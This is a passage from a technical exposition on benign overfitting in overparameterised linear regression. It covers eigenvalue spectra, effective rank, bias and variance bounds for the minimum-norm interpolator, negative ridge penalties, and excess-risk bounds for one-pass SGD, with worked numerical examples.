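∑_i s_i = n, where s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

For Gaussian inputs, and for others that concentrate in a similar way,

variance error ≈ σ² ∑_i s_i² / (n − ∑_i s_i²).

Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, write the approximation in this form and cite several earlier works that bound its error. Here κ plays the role of the effective regularisation λ̃, and s_i is roughly the fraction of the i-th weight that the interpolator recovers, which is close to 1 in the head and about λ_i/κ far into the tail.

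For λ_i = i^(−α), s_i = 1/(1 + κi^α). Replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts once gives ∑ s_i² ≈ (1 − 1/α) ∑ s_i = (1 − 1/α)n. The κ drops out, and

variance error → σ² (1 − 1/α)/(1/α) = (α − 1)σ².

With α = 2, interpolation therefore adds as much error as the label noise, and with α = 1.1 it adds a tenth as much. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, derived this limit as a total test error of ασ², starting from formulas that physicists had obtained by non-rigorous methods. Their simulations with Gaussian features and 1,024 examples followed the prediction closely. They call overfitting "tempered" when the excess risk settles at a positive constant. They also show that the error grows without limit if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as k^(−ln k), which is faster than any power.

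Because of the constant α − 1, the variance error falls smoothly to zero as α falls towards 1, but the sum of the eigenvalues, which is about 1/(α − 1), grows without limit. One way to get a benign spectrum is to let the exponent depend on n. For λ_k = k^(−(1+α_n)), Bartlett and colleagues show that the spectrum is benign if and only if α_n goes to zero more slowly than 1/n. Both parts of the variance error are then of order α_n. With α_n = 1/√n and a million examples, the variance error is about 0.001σ², compared with several per cent of σ² for the best fixed spectra in the logarithmic family unless β is very close to 1. The dimension is infinite in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from letting the spectrum change with n.

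### A few large eigenvalues and a long flat tail

A finite number of eigenvalues always has a finite sum, however slowly they decay. The tail can then be completely flat, provided d grows with n. (A fixed finite d is no use, because n eventually passes it.)

*Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) compares three spectra for a minimum-norm forecast with more predictors than observations. If the eigenvalues are equal, the forecast loses the signal, as in the calculation by Hastie and colleagues. If they fall geometrically, the forecast keeps the signal but cannot spread the noise over enough directions. For λ_k = q^k, the effective rank r_k is 1/(1 − q) at every k, so no cut-off exists once bn exceeds that number. A few large eigenvalues followed by a flat tail avoid both problems. Economists assume this kind of structure when they suppose that a few common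 factors drive many separate series.

Take n = 1,000, a head of ten eigenvalues of 0.1, and a tail of 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.00001. Head and tail each sum to 1, so half of the inputs' variance lies in directions that are individually negligible. Before the tenth direction the effective rank is small, with r_0 = 20 and r_9 = 11. After it, r_10 = 1/0.00001 = 100,000, well above bn = 10,000, so k* = 10. The tail is flat, so R_10 is also 100,000. With all the constants in the bound set to 1,

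variance error ≈ σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = (0.01 + 0.01)σ² = 0.02σ².

The table spreads the same tail sum over different numbers of directions. Its last column uses the sharper formula with κ.

| Tail directions | Each tail eigenvalue | r_10 | k* | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | infinite | – | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 | 0.12σ² |
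| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.020σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 | 0.011σ² |

With a million tail directions, the ten head directions account for almost all of the variance error, so lengthening the tail would hardly reduce it. With 2,000 tail directions, no k satisfies r_k ≥ bn, and the theorem gives only a lower bound on the variance error, a constant times σ². Using k = 10 despite the failed condition would give (0.01 + 0.5)σ² = 0.51σ², about half the sharper estimate. The rough figure is also about half the sharper one in the earlier example with 100 training examples and 200 tail directions, where the two are 0.55σ² and about 1.0σ².

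No other choice of 2,010 eigenvalues would have done noticeably better. The s_i add up to n across d directions, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ∑ s_i² is at least n²/d. Putting this into the formula gives

variance error ≥ σ² n/(d − n),

with equality when all eigenvalues are the same. For d = 2,010 the lower limit is 0.99σ². The calculation inherits the assumptions behind the formula, but the difficulty near d = n does not depend on them. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves a lower bound on the error from label noise that holds for a broad class of input distributions, and it implies that minimum-norm interpolation does badly around d = n for all of them.

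If a model always has 100 tail directions per example, the tail contributes about 0.01σ² to the variance error. This contribution does not shrink as the sample grows, so the overfitting is not benign in the strict sense, though it may be acceptable in practice.

### How large the flat part may be

Bartlett and colleagues treat a more general version, in which the head has no sharp end. The eigenvalues are

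λ_k = γ_k + ε_n for k ≤ d_n, and zero afterwards,

where γ_k decays exponentially, like e^(−k/τ) for a fixed τ. The constant ε_n could come from a little independent measurement error in every input coordinate, since this adds the same variance in every direction. Let F = ε_n d_n be the total of the flat part. The spectrum is benign if and only if d_n grows faster than n, F grows more slowly than n, and F is not exponentially small in n.

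Every benign spectrum must meet the first requirement. The upper limit on F is needed to preserve the signal, and the variance error alone would not require it. The flat part acts as a ridge penalty of about F/n. If F is comparable to n, the penalty is comparable to the largest eigenvalues and shrinks the weights that carry the signal.

The lower limit on F is less obvious. The head ends roughly where the exponential part falls below the penalty F/n, so

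k* ≈ τ ln(n/F) + a constant.

The cut-off index k* grows only logarithmically in 1/F, so F can be tiny. With n = 1,000, τ = 1, γ_k = e^(−k) and d_n = 100,000, k* is 9 if F = 1 and only 23 if F is one millionth. The head's contribution to the variance error rises from 0.009σ² to 0.023σ². But if F = e^(−1,000), k* is about 1,000, so the head has about as many directions as there are examples, and interpolation is no longer benign. Without any flat part, k* would be infinite. Adding a very small amount of variance across many directions can therefore make interpolation benign, as long as that amount isn't exponentially small in n.

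The tail does not have to be flat either. Suppose λ_k = k^(−α) with 0 < α < 1, cut off after d_n directions. Without the cutoff, the sum of the eigenvalues would be infinite, but the truncated sum is about d_n^(1−α)/(1 − α). This is small compared with n if d_n grows more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)), and the variance error vanishes if d_n grows faster than n. For α = 1/2, overfitting is therefore benign if d_n grows faster than n but more slowly than n². For α > 1, truncation does not help, because the sum is finite even without it and k* stays proportional to n.

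Based on such examples, Bartlett and colleagues describe slowly decaying or constant eigenvalues in a very high but finite dimension as the more generic case, and the fixed infinite spectrum as unusual. Mallinar and colleagues object that a real task has a fixed dimension and that the realistic limit is more data for the same task. Both are right about the limit they consider. Adding examples while keeping the same features gives the fixed-spectrum case, where the variance error usually levels off, whereas adding many weak features as the data grow may give the high-dimensional case. For a single data set, neither limit determines whether interpolation is benign, and the relevant quantity is D/n.

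### Directions near the cut-off

A benign spectrum can stop being benign after a change that looks negligible. Imanov and colleagues start from one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n². The small eigenvalues sum to 1, the implicit penalty is about 1/n, and the variance error vanishes as n grows. They then raise n of the small eigenvalues to 1/n. This changes only a fraction 1/n of them, each by less than 1/n, but the variance error now tends to 0.17σ².

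The raised eigenvalues are about as large as the penalty, so each of the n raised directions adds a fixed fraction of σ²/n to the variance error, and together they add a fixed fraction of σ². In the formula, κn tends to the golden ratio, about 1.62, so each raised direction has s_i = 1/2.62 = 0.38. Simulations with n = 240 gave a variance error of about 0.18σ², close to the predicted limit.

Liu and Xia give a version in which the added variance vanishes. Their input covariance has one eigenvalue of 1 and n³ eigenvalues of 1/n⁴. Adding independent noise of variance 1/n² to each of cn directions, for a large enough constant c, increases the average squared length of an input by only about c/n, yet it stops the interpolator's excess risk from going to zero. The increase is large compared with the original tail eigenvalues, which sum to only 1/n.

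Large eigenvalues do much less harm. Imanov and colleagues prove that any rank-k change to the covariance matrix, however big, moves ∑ s_i²/n by at most 3k/n. Multiplying a handful of eigenvalues by a million therefore barely changes the variance error.

Imanov and colleagues tried both kinds of change on real data, using 3,000 random features (the outputs of untrained artificial neurons) of small images of handwritten digits, with n = 300. Before any change, the simulated variance error was about 1.3σ², so interpolation was already far from benign. Multiplying the five largest eigenvalues by 1,000 left the error at about 1.3σ². Multiplying 300 eigenvalues below the cut-off by 1,000 raised it to about 2.7σ², as the formula predicted. Multiplying the top 20 by 1,000 raised it to about 3.4σ², although the formula predicted no change. They attribute the discrepancy to dependence between the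 large-variance and small-variance directions of real images, which the eigenvalues do not measure.

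## How much of the signal survives interpolation

A small variance error does not guarantee good predictions, because a model that predicts zero for every new input has no variance error. The minimum-norm interpolator comes close to doing this when the covariance is the identity and there are many more parameters than examples. The rest of the excess risk is bias error, which depends on the true weights w* as well as on the spectrum.

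### How the tail shrinks the head weights

The implicit penalty λ̃ that hides the noise also shrinks the signal. Tsigler and Bartlett work from an exact identity for the fitted head weights:

ŵ_h + X_hᵀA_k⁻¹X_h ŵ_h = X_hᵀA_k⁻¹y.

Suppose the labels contain no noise and the signal lies entirely in the head, so that y = X_h w*_h. If the tail is spread out, A_k is close to nλ̃I. If k is much smaller than n, X_hᵀX_h is close to n times the head covariance. The identity then splits into a separate equation for each head direction, ŵ_i(1 + λ_i/λ̃) ≈ (λ_i/λ̃)w*_i, which gives

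ŵ_i ≈ w*_i · λ_i/(λ_i + λ̃).

Ridge regression with penalty λ̃ would shrink the weights by exactly this factor if it had infinitely many examples.

The tail weights fit the missing fraction, λ̃/(λ_i + λ̃), of direction i's contribution to the training labels. Like the noise, this part of the signal does not carry over to new predictions.

This example uses the spectrum from the previous section, with n = 1,000, ten head eigenvalues of 0.1 and 100,000 tail eigenvalues of 0.00001. The tail sum is 1, so λ̃ = 0.001. The table shows what happens to the weight in a direction with each eigenvalue. For each of the three middle rows, we add a single direction with that eigenvalue to the spectrum. The signal variance of direction i is λ_i w*_i², its contribution to the variance of the noiseless label.

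| Eigenvalue | Share of the weight kept | Share of the signal variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 98% |

The loss is the square of the missing share of the weight, so a 1% error in a head weight adds almost nothing to it. Recovery falls from nearly full to almost none as the eigenvalue drops through about two orders of magnitude around λ̃.

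### Two bounds on the bias error

Bartlett and colleagues bound the bias error through the sample covariance Ĥ. The bias error is ‖Πw*‖²_H, where Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to every training input. The training inputs have no component in those directions, so ĤΠ = 0, and subtracting Ĥ from H changes nothing:

bias error = w*ᵀΠ(H − Ĥ)Πw* ≤ ‖H − Ĥ‖ ‖w*‖².

Here ‖H − Ĥ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the difference in absolute value. Its size depends on r_0, the effective rank of the whole spectrum, and the result is that

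bias error ≤ c λ_1 ‖w*‖² max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)}

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is small only if r_0/n is small, and for the least favourable signals this requirement is nearly necessary. If r_0 exceeds a certain constant times n log(1 + r_0), then for Gaussian inputs there are true weights of any given length, with label noise of variance λ_1‖w*‖², for which the excess risk is at least a constant times λ_1‖w*‖² with probability at least 1/4.

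For most signals, the bias error is much smaller than this. If w*_i = 1 in the ten head directions of the example and zero elsewhere, the total signal variance is 1. Since r_0 = 20 and ‖w*‖² = 10, the bound is about 0.14 with its constant set to 1, but the actual bias error is about 0.0001.

Tsigler and Bartlett replace the length of w* with a sum over directions:

bias error ≤ c (λ̃² ∑_{i≤k*} w*_i²/λ_i + ∑_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i²).

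Both sums follow from the shrinkage factor. A head weight falls short by about (λ̃/λ_i)w*_i, and squaring this and multiplying by λ_i gives λ̃²w*_i²/λ_i. The model shrinks a tail weight almost to zero, so the error is nearly all of its signal variance. In the example the head sum is 10 × 0.001²/0.1 = 0.0001, which agrees with the actual value. Because the head error is divided by λ_i, a weight of the same size adds ten times as much error in a head direction with eigenvalue 0.01 as in one with eigenvalue 0.1.

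This bound holds with high probability under the same conditions as their upper bound on the variance error, so it does not need independent components. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove that the bias error, averaged over random sign flips of each true weight, is at least a constant fraction of its upper bound. This result assumes that reordering the whitened components does not change their joint distribution. Wu and colleagues state a version for fixed true weights, but it requires independent components and an input distribution that is symmetric around zero. A better bound would therefore have to use knowledge of how the signs of the weights relate to the data.

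The sharper bound also shows why r_0/n appeared in the cruder one. Every head eigenvalue is at least λ̃/b and every tail eigenvalue is at most λ̃/b, so the two sums total at most a constant times λ̃‖w*‖². Since λ̃ is at most λ_1r_0/n, this gives the cruder bound without its square root.

Bounding the length of w* is a stronger assumption than it seems. Spreading a signal variance of 1 evenly over the example's tail requires all 100,000 tail weights to equal 1, so ‖w*‖² = 100,000. The cruder bound on excess risk is then about 1,400, while always predicting zero gives only 1.

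Signal in the tail does some further harm. It enters the training labels as a component that the head directions cannot explain, so it acts on the fit as extra label noise. If the tail's signal variance is E, this adds an error of order E·D/n, where D is the effective dimension. That is small compared with E itself whenever D is small compared with n, so the bound absorbs it into the constant. A formula by Hastie and colleagues makes the effect explicit:

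bias error ≈ (1 + V) ∑_i λ_i w*_i² (κ/(λ_i + κ))²,

where V is the variance error divided by σ², and κ is the number that solved ∑ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n in the previous section. In the example κ = 0.001, the same as λ̃, and V = 0.02.

### Where the signal has to lie

Benign interpolation needs both a spread-out tail and a signal concentrated in the head. The spectrum determines whether the tail is spread out, but not where the signal lies. With the example's spectrum, the variance error is 0.02σ² whatever w* is. For a signal variance of 1, the bias error is 0.0001 if the signal lies entirely in the ten head directions, 0.05 if 5% of its variance lies in the tail, and about 1 if all of it does. In the last case, the interpolator is no better than a model that always predicts zero.

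The opposite failure occurs with the fixed spectrum λ_i = 1/i². Here κ falls like 1/n², so the bias error vanishes quickly for any fixed w* of finite length. The interpolator recovers the signal, but its variance error stays near σ².

A flat tail can still cause high bias if its sum is too large. If each of the 100,000 tail eigenvalues in the example is raised from 0.00001 to 0.001, the tail is as flat as before, but its sum is now 100 and λ̃ = 0.1, equal to the head eigenvalues. The variance error falls from 0.020σ² to 0.013σ², but the head weights shrink by half and the bias error for the signal in the head rises from 0.0001 to 0.25.

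### Negative ridge penalties

When the tail shrinks the head weights too much, a negative ridge penalty λ can undo some of the damage by cancelling part of the tail's penalty. With d > n the ridge objective has no minimum for λ < 0, but Tsigler and Bartlett use the formula

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

which still makes sense as long as every eigenvalue of XXᵀ exceeds n|λ|. The resulting model no longer interpolates. Its training predictions are y + n|λ|(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, so it overshoots the labels.

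The size of the gain depends on how much the tail over-regularises. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ_2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) derives error formulas that also cover negative penalties. For the example with a tail sum of 100 and σ² = 1, these formulas give a drop in bias error from 0.25 to 0.11 when λ = −0.05, which cancels about half of the tail's penalty. The variance error rises from 0.013 to 0.048, but the excess risk still falls from 0.26 to 0.16.

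With the original tail sum of 1, cancelling half of the penalty usually increases the total error. It reduces the bias error from 0.0001 to 0.000025 but raises the variance error from 0.020σ² to 0.053σ². The total falls only if σ² is below about 0.002, a tiny fraction of the signal variance.

Low noise matters because the variance error always increases as λ decreases, so a negative penalty can only pay for itself through the bias. Tsigler and Bartlett turn this into a theorem for inputs with independent components, averaging over random signs of the true weights. Let k be the first index at which r_k/n exceeds a constant b, and let

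B_h = λ̃² ∑_{i≤k} w*_i²/λ_i

be the head's bias term at λ = 0. The best penalty is negative with high probability if the variance terms σ²k/n and σ²n/R_k and the tail's signal variance are all at most a small constant times B_h, and if r_k/n exceeds a second constant, larger than b. Put less formally, shrinkage of the head weights must be the main source of error, and the effective rank must jump from below bn to well above it at a single index.

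The requirement on the tail's signal has the same origin as the one on noise, because tail signal acts as noise in the fit and a negative penalty amplifies it. The jump in effective rank is needed because a negative λ subtracts the same amount from every eigenvalue of A_k, so those eigenvalues must already be nearly equal. In the example, with 100 tail directions per training input, they range from about 0.81 to 1.21 times the tail sum. A negative penalty can therefore cancel at most about four-fifths of the implicit penalty before some eigenvalues of A_k reach zero, and the variance error becomes very large well before that.

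If r_k/n is much larger, nearly all of the implicit penalty can be removed, which can reduce the excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor. Tsigler and Bartlett do not know whether their conditions are necessary, because they have no matching lower bound for penalties this close to the limit.

Wu and Xu study the sign of the best penalty when n and d grow in proportion. They call the signal aligned if the directions with larger input variance also have larger true weights on average. The best penalty is negative when d > n and the signal is aligned and strong relative to the noise, but it is never negative when d < n.

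The best penalty is also never negative if the true weights have the same expected size in every direction, however strong the signal is. In that case, if the noise and weights are Gaussian, ridge regression with a suitable positive penalty is the best possible estimator because the penalty matches the distribution of the weights. A negative penalty makes sense only when the head weights are larger than the tail weights, so that a uniform penalty shrinks the head too much.

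*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* gives a simple formula for the case where the tail consists of pure noise features.

 For d_0 informative features of equal variance, this 2024 paper gives the best explicit penalty as

λ_best = d_0σ²/(n‖w*‖²) − λ̃,

where λ̃ is the penalty that the noise features already supply. With the example's ten head weights of 1 and σ² = 1, the best total penalty is 10/(1,000 × 10) = 0.001. A tail sum of 1 supplies exactly that, and a tail sum of 100 supplies a hundred times too much. The formula ignores the variance error that the noise features add, so it makes the best penalty look more negative than it is when those features are not extremely numerous.

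A negative penalty can help only when predicting at new inputs. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, analyse predictions at the training inputs with fresh label noise. The interpolator has no bias error there because it reproduces the signal exactly. The best penalty is then σ² times a positive number, so it is never negative.

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) credits Kobak and co-authors (2020) with finding the effect in experiments on real data. According to *Getting Better from Worse* (2020), Kobak and co-authors trace it to a few high-variance features that carry most of the signal and many low-variance ones that regularise the fit. They also prove that adding many random features with a small total variance has the same effect as a ridge penalty. The problem remains when the labels contain no noise, because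 the tail still shrinks the head weights. Wu and colleagues construct a noiseless problem in which one-pass SGD predicts far better than the interpolator.

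## One-pass SGD: the bounds of Zou and co-authors

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the tail of the spectrum acts as an implicit penalty that reduces the effect of label noise and shrinks the signal. One-pass SGD has a similar penalty, but its size is 1/(γn), where γ is the stepsize and n is the number of examples. Earlier analyses of averaged SGD bounded the variance error by a multiple of σ²d/n, which is useless when d exceeds n. Zou and colleagues replaced d with an effective dimension that depends on the whole spectrum and can be finite even when d is infinite.

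### What one step does

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified proof by Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*. They assume Gaussian inputs and follow only the expected squared error of each weight, m_i, where Zou and colleagues follow a whole covariance matrix. One step of SGD makes the replacement

m_i ← (1 − 2γλ_i + 2γ²λ_i²) m_i + γ²λ_i (Q + σ²), with Q = ∑_j λ_j m_j.

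Q is the excess risk of the current weights. The first term shrinks the old error in direction i, and the second adds new error in proportion to λ_i. Part of the new error comes from label noise. The rest comes from Q and would occur even with exact labels, because a single example gives the error only along its own input vector. Suppose the first weight is too small by 1, the second weight is correct, and the next input is (1, 0.1) with a noiseless label. With γ = 0.1, the update adds 0.1 to the first weight, which reduces its error, and 0.01 to the second, which makes it wrong.

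For small γλ_i, the old error in direction i shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2γλ_i n) over n steps. SGD therefore has time to learn the directions whose eigenvalues are well above 1/(γn), and barely moves the weights in those well below. This gives its cut-off index:

k* = max{k : λ_k ≥ 1/(γn)}.

In a direction that SGD has had time to learn, the shrinkage balances the new error when m_i is about γ(Q + σ²)/2. That level is roughly the same in every such direction, and more examples do not lower it. This is why the analysis concerns the averaged weights.

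### The assumptions

The theorem does not require Gaussian inputs. Its main assumption is that, for some constant α (unrelated to the power-law exponent of the earlier sections) and every symmetric matrix A without negative eigenvalues,

E[x xᵀ A x xᵀ] ⪯ α tr(HA) H.

E denotes the average over inputs, and M ⪯ N means that vᵀMv ≤ vᵀNv for every vector v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the condition holds if and only if, for every vector v, the average of (vᵀx)⁴ is at most α times the square of the average of (vᵀx)². Gaussian inputs satisfy it with α = 3, and α is always at least 1.

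The condition also holds if the whitened input has sub-Gaussian tails in every direction, not only along the eigenvectors of H, with one common constant. The components of the whitened input need not be independent. The counterexample of Tsigler and Bartlett multiplies each input by √2 or 0 at random, which only doubles the constant in the condition, from 3 to 6 for Gaussian inputs. A zero input rules out exact interpolation, but SGD makes no update on it, and the bounds hold with half the stepsize limit.

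The condition excludes some simple distributions. If x is the i-th coordinate vector with probability p_i, then α must be at least 1/p_i for every i, so no finite α works when there are infinitely many coordinates. Zou and colleagues conjecture that a modified proof would cover this case. Their variance bound already covers it, because it requires only E[‖x‖² x xᵀ] ⪯ R²H for some constant R, which holds here with R = 1.

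The theorem requires only a mild condition on the noise, E[ξ² x xᵀ] ⪯ σ²H, where ξ = y − ⟨w*, x⟩ is the error of the best linear predictor. Equality holds if the noise is independent of the input and has variance σ². The size of the noise may also vary with the input, and the average label need not be linear in the input.

Finally, the stepsize must satisfy

γ < 1/(α tr H).

The average squared length of an input is tr H. If γ‖x‖² exceeds 2, the update overshoots so far that the error on that example grows. For Gaussian inputs without label noise, the total squared error ∑ m_i falls at every step if γ(tr H + 2λ_1) < 2, by the recursion for m_i. The theorem's limit on γ, 1/(3 tr H), is two to six times smaller than this condition requires. Under the theorem's limit, 1/(γn) is larger than α tr(H)/n, so the implicit penalty of SGD always exceeds that of the interpolator, which is at most tr(H)/n.

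### The bound, term by term

Let SGD start from zero. (From another starting point w_0, replace w* with w* − w_0 throughout.) Write

D = k* + (γn)² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i²,

which is the effective dimension for λ̃ = 1/(γn). In the convention for excess risk used so far, without the factor ½, the theorem of Zou and colleagues is

excess risk ≤ 4 (B + G + V),

where

B = (1/(γn))² ∑_{i≤k*} w*_i²/λ_i + ∑_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i²,

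V = σ²/(1 − γα tr H) · D/n,

G = 2α/(1 − γα tr H) · ((1/(γn)) ∑_{i≤k*} w*_i² + ∑_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i²) · D/n.

If the noise is independent of the inputs, the factor 4 becomes 2. The denominators go to zero as γ approaches its limit. At half the limit, γ = 1/(2α tr H), they equal ½.

B is the error that would remain if every step used the exact average gradient instead of the gradient on one example. The error in direction i would then be (1 − γλ_i)^t w*_i after t steps. In the head, these errors add up over the run to at most w*_i/(γλ_i), so the averaged weight is off by at most w*_i/(γλ_i n). Squaring this and multiplying by λ_i gives the head part of B. In the tail, SGD has learned almost nothing, so nearly all of the signal variance remains as error. This formula matches Tsigler and Bartlett's bound on the interpolator's bias error, with 1/(γn) as the penalty.

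V bounds the variance error. Apart from the denominator, V equals σ²(k*/n + nγ² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i²). If all d eigenvalues exceed 1/(γn), then D = d and V reduces to the classical σ²d/n.

G comes from the randomness of the gradients. It is present even without label noise and depends on w*, so it belongs to the bias error as defined earlier, although Zou and colleagues include it in an "effective variance". Q and σ² enter the recursion for m_i in the same way, so the excess risk during the run acts as extra label noise. The middle factor of G is, up to a constant, the average of Q over the n steps of a noiseless run. It is at most the signal variance ∑ λ_i w*_i², because 1/(γn) ≤ λ_i in the head. When w* has finite length and γ is half its limit, B and G together shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

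### A power-law example

Take Gaussian inputs with λ_i = i^(−2), true weights w*_i = 1/i, n = 1,000 and γ = 1/π². Here tr H = π²/6, so the limit on the stepsize is 2/π², and γ is half of it. The threshold 1/(γn) is 0.00987. Since 1/10² = 0.01 lies just above it and 1/11² below it, k* = 10. The sum of squared tail eigenvalues is 0.000287, so

k*/n + nγ² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i² = 0.010 + 0.003 = 0.013,

and D is about 13, although the model has infinitely many parameters.

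| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| B, head | 0.00097 |
| B, tail | 0.00029 |
| G | 0.0024 |
| V | 0.026σ² |

For the same spectrum, the interpolator's variance error is close to σ² at every sample size. The variance error of SGD, calculated directly, is about 0.007σ². The bracketed term in the theorem's bound, 0.013, overestimates this by a factor of about two, and the bound with its full constant overestimates it by a factor of about seven.

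The theorem also overstates the effect of random gradients. Its value of G equals what label noise with variance 0.09 would contribute to V. Summing the recursion for m_i over a noiseless run shows that Q is at most 0.01 on average, so the real effect is equivalent to that of much weaker label noise.

### Where the variance bound comes from

The proof considers a run that starts at w*, so that only label noise moves the weights. The deviation η_t from w* satisfies

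η_t = (I − γx_t x_tᵀ) η_{t−1} + γξ_t x_t, with η_0 = 0.

Let C_t be the average of η_t η_tᵀ. Each example is independent of the earlier ones, so

C_t = (I − γH) C_{t−1} (I − γH) + γ² (E[x xᵀ C_{t−1} x xᵀ] − H C_{t−1} H) + γ² E[ξ² x xᵀ].

The first term is the shrinkage that exact gradients would cause, the second is the contribution of random gradients, and the third is fresh label noise.

The next step is a crude bound, which Zou and colleagues take from earlier work by Jain and co-authors:

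C_t ⪯ cI, where c = γσ²/(1 − γα tr H).

Induction is enough to prove it. If C_{t−1} ⪯ cI, the fourth-moment and noise conditions give

C_t ⪯ cI − γ(2c − γα tr(H) c − γσ²)H.

For this value of c, the expression in brackets equals c, which is positive, so C_t ⪯ cI as well.

The crude bound on the variance is the same in every direction, however small the eigenvalue. Used alone, it would give a tail contribution of order γσ² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i. For the earlier spectrum of ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and 100,000 of 0.00001, with n = 1,000 and γ = 1/12 (half the limit for Gaussian inputs), the tail would contribute 0.083σ², and this would not shrink as n grows.

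The refinement is to use the crude bound only inside the random-gradient term, which it limits to γ²α tr(H) c H. Together with the label noise, this gives

C_t ⪯ (I − γH) C_{t−1} (I − γH) + (γ²σ²/(1 − γα tr H)) H,

and unrolling the recursion gives

C_t ⪯ c (I − (I − γH)^t).

The variance of the i-th weight is now at most c(1 − (1 − γλ_i)^t). When λ_i is tiny, this bound is about cγλ_i t, because noise has had little time to build up.

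It remains to average the weight vectors. On average, a deviation at step t shrinks by a factor (1 − γλ_i)^(k−t) by step k, so its effect on all later weight vectors is a geometric sum, which contributes another factor of the form 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^(n−t). Both factors are at most 1 − (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ, and therefore

variance error ≤ (2σ²/(n(1 − γα tr H))) ∑_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ)².

The quantity 1 − (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ is at most 1 and at most γnλ_i. Applying the first bound to eigenvalues of at least 1/(γn) and the second to smaller ones bounds the sum by D = k* + (γn)² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i². In the flat-tail example, the tail's contribution to D/n falls from 0.083 to 0.00007.

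Meterez and colleagues derive the same upper bounds from their recursion for the m_i, using ordinary vectors and matrices instead of operators on matrices. They also cover mini-batches, where each step averages the gradients of b examples. For a given number of steps, the variance bound falls by a factor of b, and the largest permitted stepsize rises towards 1/λ_1 as b grows.

### The matching lower bound

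No better analysis could improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor. Zou and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise independent of the inputs, n ≥ 500 and γ < 1/λ_1, the excess risk is at least a constant times the sum of the same terms. For the label-noise part, they drop the random-gradient term from the recursion for C_t, which can only make C_t smaller, and find

C_t ⪰ (γσ²/2)(I − (I − γH)^(2t)).

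The lower bound on G needs a fourth-moment condition in the opposite direction,

E[x xᵀ A x xᵀ] − HAH ⪰ β tr(HA) H,

so that random gradients really do spread error into every direction. Zou and colleagues give β = 2 for Gaussian inputs. Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, correct this to β = 1 for more than one dimension. The difference changes the lower bound on G by a factor of 2 and nothing else.

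With the stepsize at half its limit, the upper bound on the variance error is a hundred times the lower bound. The theorem is therefore useful for finding rates and comparing spectra, but not for predicting the error on one data set. The dependence on k* and the tail eigenvalues is nevertheless exact, and later work such as *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) uses the same cut-off index and effective dimension.

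### Rates for four spectra

Zou and colleagues work out the excess risk for four kinds of spectrum, assuming that w* has bounded length. The logarithms are natural, and the table omits constants.

| Eigenvalues | k* | Excess risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| n^p equal ones with sum 1, then equal ones with sum 1 up to d = n^q (0 < p < 1 < q) | n^p | n^(p−1) + n^(1−q) |
| k^(−a), with a > 1 | n^(1/a) | n^(−(a−1)/a) |
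| 1/(k ln^β(k+1)), with β > 1 | n/ln^β n | 1/ln^β n |
| e^(−k) | ln n | (ln n)/n |

For λ_k = k^(−2), the excess risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n. In the worked example, raising n from 1,000 to 4,000 roughly halves D/n, from 0.013 to 0.0066, consistent with this rate.

The interpolator's variance error never vanishes for the power laws or the exponential spectrum, because the interpolator needs a longer tail. SGD does not need a long tail, because its penalty does not come from the tail. For SGD, faster decay only reduces k* and the sum of squared tail eigenvalues.

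### How much noise SGD fits

A vanishing excess risk is not yet benign overfitting, which also requires a training error below the noise level. The theorem says nothing about training error, but a similar calculation limits how far it can fall. The drop below σ² is at most twice the average share of a label's noise that the fitted value at the same input reproduces. Direction i adds at most 1/n to this share, and at most γλ_i/2. For independent noise, the expected training error is therefore at least

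σ² (1 − 2k*/n − γ ∑_{i>k*} λ_i).

The drop is also at most γ tr(H) σ². Under the theorem's stepsize limit this is less than σ²/α, which is a third of the noise variance for Gaussian inputs, so one-pass SGD at these stepsizes cannot come close to interpolating noisy labels.

If the variance error vanishes, so does k*/n, and the remaining drop in training error below the noise level must come from the tail sum. For a fixed infinite spectrum, k* grows with n, so the tail sum beyond k* shrinks to zero and the training error approaches the noise level. In the flat-tail example, n and the number of tail directions can grow together while the tail eigenvalues still sum to 1. The variance error then vanishes, but SGD with γ = 1/12 still fits about 8% of the noise variance.

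These formulas account for the three simulations with d = 2,000 in the first section, of which only the middle one showed benign overfitting:

- For λ_i = 1/i, k*/n and the tail term nγ² ∑_{i>k*} λ_i² are both about γ. The variance error therefore stays at order γσ² until γn approaches d, and SGD overfits without predicting well.
- For λ_i = 1/(i (ln i)²) in infinite dimension, the limit on the drop in training error shrinks only like 1/ln n, while the variance error shrinks like 1/(ln n)². SGD can keep fitting some noise long after its predictions have become good.
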